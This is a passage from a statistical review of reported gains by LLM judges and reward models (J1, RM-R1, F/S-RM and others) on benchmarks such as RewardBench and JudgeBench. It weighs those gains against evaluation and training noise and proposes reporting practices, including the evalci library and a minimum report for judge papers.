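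Whitehouse and colleagues also say that J1 beats judges distilled from DeepSeek-R1 "across all benchmarks by large margins" when both start from the same base model. At 70B, the margins are large on RewardBench, JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval (6.4 to 14.7 points), but they are 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2 points on the other three benchmarks.

### RM-R1's training steps

*RM-R1* builds its 32B judge in stages and reports RewardBench scores after each change. The starting point is Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct with no judge training.

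| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 | +3.7 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 | +0.6 |
| With task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 | +0.7 |
| With distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 | +0.6 |

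The standard error of each step is about 0.6 or 0.7 points. Plain reinforcement learning gained more than five standard errors and accounts for two-thirds of the total improvement. Each later step gained about one standard error. The paper nevertheless describes reinforcement learning alone as insufficient and, in its conclusion, calls task classification and distillation indispensable.

The scores on individual sections give better evidence for one of these changes, task classification, which tells the judge to solve a reasoning problem itself before comparing the answers. The Reasoning score rose by 2.1 points when the team added it. This is about 3.5 standard errors, which would remain significant after correcting for testing three steps on four sections. But if the judge's results on the six language versions of each code problem were perfectly correlated, the gain would be only 2.2 standard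 errors and would not be significant after the correction.

Distillation means first training the judge on analyses written by stronger models. *RM-R1* says this improves performance "across all axes", but the Reasoning score fell by 1.1 points. The overall gain comes mostly from Chat, where the score rose by 3.0 points, or about 11 pairs.

The comparison with ordinary supervised training tests whether reasoning helps. The supervised judge learned from the same data to output the answer directly.

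| Benchmark | Supervised | RM-R1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 91.4 | +0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 79.1 | +3.7 |
| RMB | 65.9 | 73.0 | +7.1 |

The RewardBench gap is less than one standard error. The RM-Bench gap is between 2.8 and 3.7 standard errors, depending on how strongly the nine comparisons on each prompt are correlated. The RMB gap would be more than 20 standard errors if all its test cases were independent, and it would stay clearly significant with a design effect of ten. A second comparison, on about 9,000 training examples, shows the same pattern. A judge trained on written analyses leads a supervised one by 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. Reasoning training therefore seems to help, but the improvement barely shows on RewardBench.

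RM-R1's claim to beat all earlier reward models depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. The 14B version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.6 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, against 78.8 for INF-ORM, a 70B scalar model. RM-R1 leads by 10.6 points on RM-Bench but trails by 6.2 on RewardBench and 2.0 on RMB, so giving RewardBench more weight could put INF-ORM ahead.

### Small gains in the 2026 papers

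Wu and colleagues report that F/S-RM's 8B hybrid mode "even improves over" full reasoning on JudgeBench, by 0.57 points. That is a net lead of four verdicts out of 700, which can never be significant under McNemar's exact test. Elsewhere they call changes of up to 0.7 points negligible, and that description fits this gain better. Their main claim, that the hybrid mode saves 22.5% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, doesn't depend on a gain.

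In an ablation in the same paper, skipping the first training stage lowered the 4B judge's JudgeBench score by 14.3 points, but the 8B judge's by only 1.7. Wu and colleagues explain that the 4B judge often failed to reach a definite verdict, so much of its drop reflects unfinished judgments. Since there was only one run, the drop could also come from an unlucky seed, like the outlier that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found.

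Raj and colleagues' judge scores 88.3 on a subset of JudgeBench, compared with 87.4 for the 235B judge. If the subset comes from the 350 GPT-4o pairs, the lead is about three pairs at most, which is too few to be statistically significant no matter how many pairs only one of the judges gets right. Limiting the output of Raj and colleagues' judge to 4,096 tokens lowered its score to 83.7, a drop about five times as large as the reported lead, because some analyses ended before the verdict. J1's evaluation used the same limit, whereas F/S-RM's allowed 8,192 tokens in total.

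AdaJudge shows that small samples are a problem for scalar models too. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, it scores 66.0 on JudgeBench against 64.0 for a simpler design, a lead of seven pairs. This lead would be significant only if the two models differed on no more than 12 pairs, but by Wang's rule they should differ on about 80.

Eval-Skill's main gains are much larger. On RewardBench 2, adding a skill raised Qwen3-8B from 57.0 to 70.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 68.3 to 86.8. For Qwen3-8B, the gain is about seven standard errors. Yue and colleagues chose the skills using items excluded from the test, so the selection did not inflate the scores. The contribution of their search for a good skill is less clear. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a skill written without the search scored 84.9, and the search added 1.9 points, or about 1.3 standard errors. The standard error is large because Precise Instruction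 Following has only 60 test items left but counts for a fifth of the average.

### Gains over untrained models

The largest gains in these papers are over models with no judge training. J1-70B beats Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by 7.9 points on RewardBench, 13.2 on RM-Bench, 11.4 on JudgeBench and 17.1 on FollowBenchEval. The last two gains equal 40 and 35 pairs, and would be significant even if the two models differed on every pair. At 8B, J1 gains 16.2 points on RewardBench and 19.4 on RM-Bench.

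Noise can't explain gains this large, but better judgment may not account for all of the improvement. Training also teaches a model to follow the judging prompt and finish with a readable verdict. Some of the untrained baseline scores, such as Llama-3.1-8B's on RewardBench, also come from other sources.

On PPE Preference, which records which answers people preferred, J1-70B scores 66.3 and Llama without J1's training scores 65.9. This 0.4-point gap is less than one standard error on 10,200 pairs. J1's training clearly improved the 70B model's ability to recognise correct answers, but did not measurably improve its agreement with human preferences.

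### The gains sorted

To account for differences between training runs, the table below adds a standard deviation of 0.8 points for each trained judge, the value from *SD-Search*. A gain is "clearly above" the noise if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors with this included. It is "within" the noise if it is at most about one standard error when only evaluation noise is counted. All other gains are "unresolved".

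| Comparison | Benchmark | Gain | Evaluation standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-70B over untrained Llama | RewardBench | +7.9 | 13 | Clearly above |
| J1-70B over untrained Llama | JudgeBench | +11.4 | 4.3 | Clearly above |
| J1-8B over EvalPlanner-8B | JudgeBench | +11.7 | 4.6 | Clearly above |
| J1-8B over EvalPlanner-8B | RM-Bench | +5.3 | 3.7 to 4.9 | Clearly above |
| J1-70B over EvalPlanner-70B | PPE Correctness | +2.7 | 3.6 to 6.7 | Clearly above, narrowly |
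| RM-R1, reinforcement learning step | RewardBench | +3.7 | 5.4 | Clearly above |
| RM-R1 over supervised training | RM-Bench | +3.7 | 2.8 to 3.7 | Clearly above, narrowly |
| Eval-Skill over no skill, Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | +13.4 | 7.5 | Clearly above |
| J1-8B over EvalPlanner-8B | RewardBench | +2.7 | 3.5 | Unresolved |
| J1-70B over EvalPlanner-70B | JudgeBench | +3.4 | 1.3 | Unresolved |
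| J1-70B over EvalPlanner-70B | FollowBenchEval | +3.9 | 1.2 | Unresolved |
| RM-R1, last three steps together | RewardBench | +1.9 | 3.0 | Unresolved |
| J1-70B against EvalPlanner-70B | RewardBench | −0.5 | −1.0 | Within |
| J1-70B over EvalPlanner-70B | RM-Bench | +0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Within |
| RM-R1, each of the last three steps | RewardBench | +0.6 or +0.7 | about 1 | Within |
| RM-R1 over supervised training | RewardBench | +0.5 | 0.8 | Within |
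| Gnani-Evon judge over 235B judge | JudgeBench subset | +0.9 | about 0.5 | Within |

The 0.8-point allowance for seed noise is rough, because nobody has measured the seed noise of these judges. If the allowance were 0.4 points, the typical value in the experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, J1-8B's lead on RewardBench and RM-R1's combined 1.9 points would both move to "clearly above". The results within the noise would remain within it.

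### Do several small gains add up?

A defender of J1-70B could object to testing each benchmark separately, because a judge that scores slightly higher on almost all of them is probably better, even if no single gain is significant.

The reply is sound in principle, because averaging over benchmarks reduces the noise. J1-70B's gain on PPE Correctness is convincing by itself. Of its five other gaps with EvalPlanner, four are positive, which is weak evidence, since five coin tosses produce at least four heads 19% of the time. The sizes of the five gaps are more informative. Their average is 1.6 points with a standard error of 0.9, which puts it 1.8 standard errors above zero. This is stronger evidence than any of the five gives alone, but it is still short of significance.

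All five gaps also depend on the same two training runs, however. If training luck shifts all benchmarks equally, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average gain}) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{k^2} + \tau^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard error on benchmark $i$ and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the gap due to training luck. Adding benchmarks shrinks the first term but not the second. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, $\tau$ is 1.1, and J1's average gain falls from 1.8 standard errors to 1.1.

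Benchmarks that share items also provide less evidence than the same number of benchmarks with no items in common. RewardBench and RM-Bench share code problems, so a judge that does well on those problems by chance scores higher on both. The effect on J1's average is probably small, because code is only an eighth of the RewardBench score and a quarter of the RM-Bench score.

Small gains are more persuasive when they recur across separate training runs, because training noise partly averages out. Miao and colleagues trained AdaJudge on three base models and compared it with two simpler designs on each. AdaJudge beat the better of the two every time, by 7, 9 and 13 pairs on JudgeBench and by 1.4, 3.8 and 1.8 points on RM-Bench. The RM-Bench gains average 2.3 points, or about 2.1 standard errors with training noise included. However, all three models were tested on the same prompts, and if those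 prompts suit AdaJudge's design, the average gain could be as low as 1.4 standard errors.

The small gains from RM-R1's last three steps are not independent. A score that is high by chance after one step makes that step look better and the next one worse. Together the gains total 1.9 points, which is the difference between the first and last checkpoints, so they amount to a single comparison. The rising order is some evidence of improvement, because four equally good judges would land in that order only one time in 24 if the team fixed the sequence in advance. If developers instead try several additions and keep only those that raise the score, the published scores will always rise, even if none of the additions helps.

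## Reporting practices that would make comparisons trustworthy

A team that has tested two judges on the same benchmark already has most of the data for a proper comparison, because its item-by-item verdicts contain the counts that published tables leave out. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that the statistical tools exist but are used unevenly. Several authors have proposed reporting rules that cover different sources of noise, but none of these rules covers random variation between training runs.

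### Existing proposals

Miller recommends that results tables give the number of items, the number of clusters if items are related, and the standard error in brackets beneath each score. A second table should give the difference between each pair of models, with its paired standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' results. In Miller's example, a fictional model called Galleon leads another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points (paired standard error 0.7) on a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions, but trails by 3.1 points (2.1) on HumanEval and 2.7 points (1.7) on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead is significant, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks.

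Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' results on popular benchmarks. Pairing two models' results by question multiplies the standard error of their difference by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so these correlations make it 16 to 45% smaller without more data.

Miller also recommends sampling several answers per question and checking before the test whether the benchmark is large enough to detect the gain of interest. If a model answers without reasoning, researchers can use the probability it assigns to the correct answer as its score, which removes decoding noise. If a judge writes an analysis before its verdict, researchers still need to run it several times.

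Ayyagari's protocol for leaderboards that rank models by a judge's verdicts starts with at least five runs of the judge and a confidence interval for the flip rate. It also splits the flip rate into the share of items on which the judge ever changed its verdict and the rate at which two runs disagree on those items. The first figure rises with the number of runs, so it is comparable only across studies that used the same number. Five runs give only a rough estimate for a single item. If a model loses all five comparisons on a prompt, the Wilson interval for its chance of winning still extends to 43%.

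The protocol treats two neighbouring models as tied unless a paired bootstrap can separate them. Ayyagari warns against two shortcuts. Checking whether the models' confidence intervals overlap finds too many ties, because it ignores that both models answered the same prompts. Testing each model's win rate against 50% finds too few, because two models can both clearly beat the reference response without differing from each other.

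Ayyagari also advises leaderboards to publish the scores from every run, prevent the provider from returning stored answers, and use judges from at least two model families. Of the 15 model orderings Ayyagari predicted, 12 held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge.

Yagubyan recommends at least ten trials per item, run at temperature zero and in random order. For a publication, Yagubyan recommends 20 trials and two judges, and for a leaderboard or a decision to release a model, 50 trials. Yagubyan also suggests testing different wordings of the prompt, since rewording it changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

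These trial counts are higher than most papers on judges need. They are based on how many votes it takes to settle the verdict on one item, but a benchmark score averages over hundreds of items, so most flips cancel out. A majority vote also changes the expected score, so it makes sense only if the judge will be used with majority voting in practice. Splitting the trials evenly between the two orders would work better than randomizing the order.

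The advice to use several judges is meant for studies that use a judge to rank other models. When a study tests the judge itself, the closest equivalent is to try the training method on more than one base model.

### What evalci computes

*evalci* is a Python library that does most of these calculations from a table of results. Each row is one verdict, with columns for the item, the model and the score. Optional columns give the benchmark section and, if a model judged the same item several times, the sample number. The library can also load result files from lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, two common evaluation programs.

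| Function | What it computes |
|---|---|
| `ci` | A confidence interval for one model's score |
| `compare` | The difference between two models, with an interval and a p-value |
| `multi_compare` | The differences between all pairs of models, corrected for the number of comparisons |
| `cluster_ci` | An interval that allows for related items or repeated samples |
| `power` | The number of items needed to detect a given gain, or the power of a given number |
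| `report` | A sentence or table that states the result |

For paired results, `compare` in *evalci* offers McNemar's test, a bootstrap and a permutation test. If two judges are interchangeable, swapping their results on an item makes no difference. The permutation test therefore flips the sign of each item's difference at random, many times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The example in the documentation reports a gain of 3.4 points on 1,319 items, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.3 and p = 0.025.

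The paper on the library reanalyses published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 exam questions. It compares all 36 pairs and applies the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Without the correction, all three would have been significant at the 5% level, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03.

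Only the overall scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. If the models' scores on each question had a typical correlation of 0.5, a paired test would probably have confirmed all three gaps. Publishing item-by-item results can therefore help readers confirm real gains as well as identify doubtful ones.

Using *evalci* on reward model benchmarks takes some extra work. The `compare` function weights every row equally, but RewardBench's headline score is an average of four section scores, so users have to compare each section and combine the variances themselves. On RM-Bench, they can pass the differences between two judges to `cluster_ci`, with the nine comparisons on each prompt as a cluster. The standard formula in `power` assumes that the two models are tested on different items, which usually overstates the number of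 items a paired test needs. The results table has no column for the training seed, so judges from separate training runs count as different models.

### More runs, more items or more training seeds

Suppose a judge scores 60% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, where $p_i$ is its probability of judging pair $i$ correctly, $\mathrm{Var}(p_i) = 0.16$, and the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.08. One run has a standard error of 2.6 points. Five runs reduce it only to 2.2, and unlimited runs to 2.1, because reruns don't reduce the variance that comes from differences in difficulty between pairs.

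Adding items reduces the standard error more than rerunning the same ones. If the judge does equally well on both sets, adding the 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses and running all 620 pairs once gives a standard error of 2.0 points, which is lower than any number of reruns on the original 350 pairs can achieve.

Reruns are more useful when comparing two judges on the same items, because pairing cancels much of the variation in item difficulty but leaves both judges' decoding noise. The table adds a second judge with the same two variances as the first. For $p_i^B - p_i^A$, the table uses an assumed variance of 0.08 for two typical judges, which agrees with Wang's rule, and 0.02 for two close versions of one judge.

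| Runs per judge | Standard error of one score | Gap between typical judges | Gap between close versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

For close versions, five runs lower the minimum detectable difference from 6.4 to 3.4 points. Wang reports a similar effect for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the gap between the two runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

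Rerunning the evaluation or adding items does not reduce training noise. At the seed noise assumed earlier, training noise alone would give the gap between two judges a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. On JudgeBench, this is smaller than the noise from the items, so adding items should come first. On RewardBench, the evaluation noise in the gap is only about 0.6 points, so extra training runs would help more than any number of evaluation reruns. Three training runs per method would reduce the training noise in the gap from 1.1 to 0.7 points.

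Evaluating judges from three training runs once each takes as many judgments as evaluating one judge three times. Both approaches average out the same amount of decoding noise, but using three training runs also averages out some training noise.

Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would predict on one benchmark, and fewer did on another. A paired test can therefore find a real difference between two models trained with the same recipe.

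A small pilot can show which source of noise is largest. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 120 questions about Office documents. They collected three sets of responses from each system and had a panel of judges grade every set three times. The standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.45 points between sets of responses, but only 0.15 to 0.18 between gradings of the same set, so they recommend prioritizing new responses over extra gradings.

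Shaik and colleagues multiply the standard error by 4.30 instead of 1.96 because they have only three sets of responses, which give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. A comparison of two methods with three training runs each needs a multiplier of about 2.78 if training noise dominates. Shaik and colleagues' intervals apply only to the 120 questions tested, so the 2.5-point lead of GPT-5.5 Thinking over Claude Opus 4.7 might not hold on new questions.

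### A minimum report for a judge paper

The following items would let readers check most of the gains that papers on judges report.

| What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every verdict on every item, in both response orders | Readers can count discordant items and apply either scoring rule |
| Prompt, temperature, number of samples or votes, output limit, number format, hardware and software version | Each of these can change the score without any change in the judge |
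| The paired difference from each main baseline, with a 95% interval | Readers can't calculate this from two average scores |
| The number of training runs per method, and the score of each run | One run can't show whether the method or the seed caused a gain |
| The rule for choosing the checkpoint, fixed in advance on separate data | Choosing by benchmark score inflates that score |
| Baselines rerun on the same items, with the same scoring and number of samples | Copied scores may follow other rules |

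Papers should test baselines with the prompts they were trained with, since the shared prompt that Yue and colleagues used probably lowered one RM-R1 judge's score by about eight points. If a baseline is no longer available, the table should mark its score as copied. Reporting how many outputs had no readable verdict also helps, since a judge can gain several points just by finishing its answers.

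Here is an example row from such a report, with **invented numbers**. In this example, a team trained each method three times and collected one verdict per response order from each judge.

| Benchmark | New judge (three training runs) | Baseline (three training runs) | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, 350 GPT-4o pairs (invented) | 64.1 (63.4, 64.9, 64.0) | 60.9 (60.1, 61.7, 60.9) | +3.2 | 1.7 | −0.2 to +6.6 | 52.1 against 49.3 |

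The main scores are averages over both orders. The standard error combines 1.6 points from the items and verdicts with 0.6 from the training runs. A note below the row would list the settings, such as temperature 0.6, a limit of 8,192 tokens, BF16 and the exact vLLM version. It would also state that the team chose each checkpoint by its accuracy on 1,000 held-out training pairs.

In this example, all three runs of the new method beat all three runs of the baseline, but the interval still includes zero because all six judges were tested on the same 350 pairs, which may happen to favor the new method.

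### Cost and the case for leaving error bars out

Retraining a large judge several times may cost more than a team can afford, but repeated evaluation usually takes much less compute. Five runs in both response orders take 3,500 judgments on JudgeBench and about 30,000 on RewardBench, while J1's training generates about 110,000 judgments in one pass through its 22,000 pairs. On RM-Bench, however, the same runs would take about 119,000 judgments, so a single run in each order is a reasonable compromise. Ayyagari accepts that reruns are a real expense in work such as prompt engineering, where judging uses most of the computing budget.

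To limit training costs, a team could repeat the training with a small model and train the large one only once. Seed noise may differ between model sizes, though, as it did in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. A team that can afford only one run can still publish a sound result if it claims only that its released checkpoint beats the baseline's, not that its training method is better.

Error bars add little to some large gains, such as J1-70B's 11.4-point gain over untrained Llama on JudgeBench. Wang has a related complaint about the error bars in Meta's report on Llama 3, which apply to individual scores. Readers could calculate these error bars themselves from the accuracy and the number of questions, and these error bars are too wide for comparing two models on the same questions. This is a good reason to publish the interval for the paired difference instead.

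The size of a gain is also a poor guide to its certainty, because benchmarks differ so much in size. But error bars can't reveal every problem with a large gain. F/S-RM's 13-point lead over J1-70B on JudgeBench would pass any significance test, even though most of it comes from mismatched scoring rules. Rerunning the baseline under the same protocol is the only way to prevent this kind of mistake.

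### What statistical significance can't show

**Wrong labels.** A significance test takes the benchmark's labels as correct. Suppose a share $e$ of pairs have the wrong response marked as better, and these errors are unrelated to the judge's own mistakes. A judge with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

and a true gain of $\Delta$ appears as $(1-2e)\Delta$. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect judge would score 95%, and a three-point gain would look like 2.7 points.

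Random errors like these only hide part of a gain, but systematic errors can create one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 judged which response was better for some of RewardBench's Chat Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. A larger benchmark with the same bias would only make this advantage more statistically significant.

How well the labels are checked also varies within a benchmark. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues checked every Math item by hand. For Factuality, they relied on two language models agreeing about which responses were accurate, and checked only a sample themselves.

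The best models now score about 95% on RewardBench, which leaves little room for improvement, and some of the remaining errors may come from bad labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* calls the benchmark "no longer relevant" for evaluating recent top models. The ten scalar models in Wu and colleagues' table range from 89.0 to 95.1 on RewardBench, but from 68.3 to 82.6 on RM-Bench and from 59.7 to 73.4 on JudgeBench.

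The order of the models also changes between benchmarks. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 1.3 points on RewardBench but trails it by 11.5 on RM-Bench and 9.2 on JudgeBench. Malik and colleagues found that it also trails by 5.9 points on RewardBench 2. Even if the RewardBench lead were statistically significant, it would be a poor reason to prefer the Gemma model.

**Contamination.** If a judge saw the test items or close copies of them during training, its advantage on those items is repeatable, so a significance test will confirm it even though it won't carry over to new items. Developers can also tune their models to a popular benchmark without training on its items. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench versions were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own, and suggest that some developers may have optimised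 for the first version.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, according to both Malik and colleagues and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Differences between the benchmarks weaken this drop as evidence of contamination. Most of RewardBench 2 requires picking the best of four responses instead of two, and its new items are harder. A model that wins 95% of single comparisons would win three independent ones only 86% of the time ($0.95^3$), so the format alone could account for about nine points.

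A reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't always produce better results when developers use it. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on choosing the best of 16 answers from a language model. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. That correlation is strong, but it comes from models with a wide range of scores, so it is weak evidence of how two reward models one to three points apart would compare.

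They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similar final scores, close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimization achieved. Reward models built from a different base model than the one being trained did much worse, even with high benchmark scores.

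Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but "not sufficient". In their experiment, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark had little effect on the trained model, so a gain of one to three points is not by itself a reason to expect better training. Showing that a new judge is better for training requires training language models with both the new judge and the baseline, using several seeds for each.
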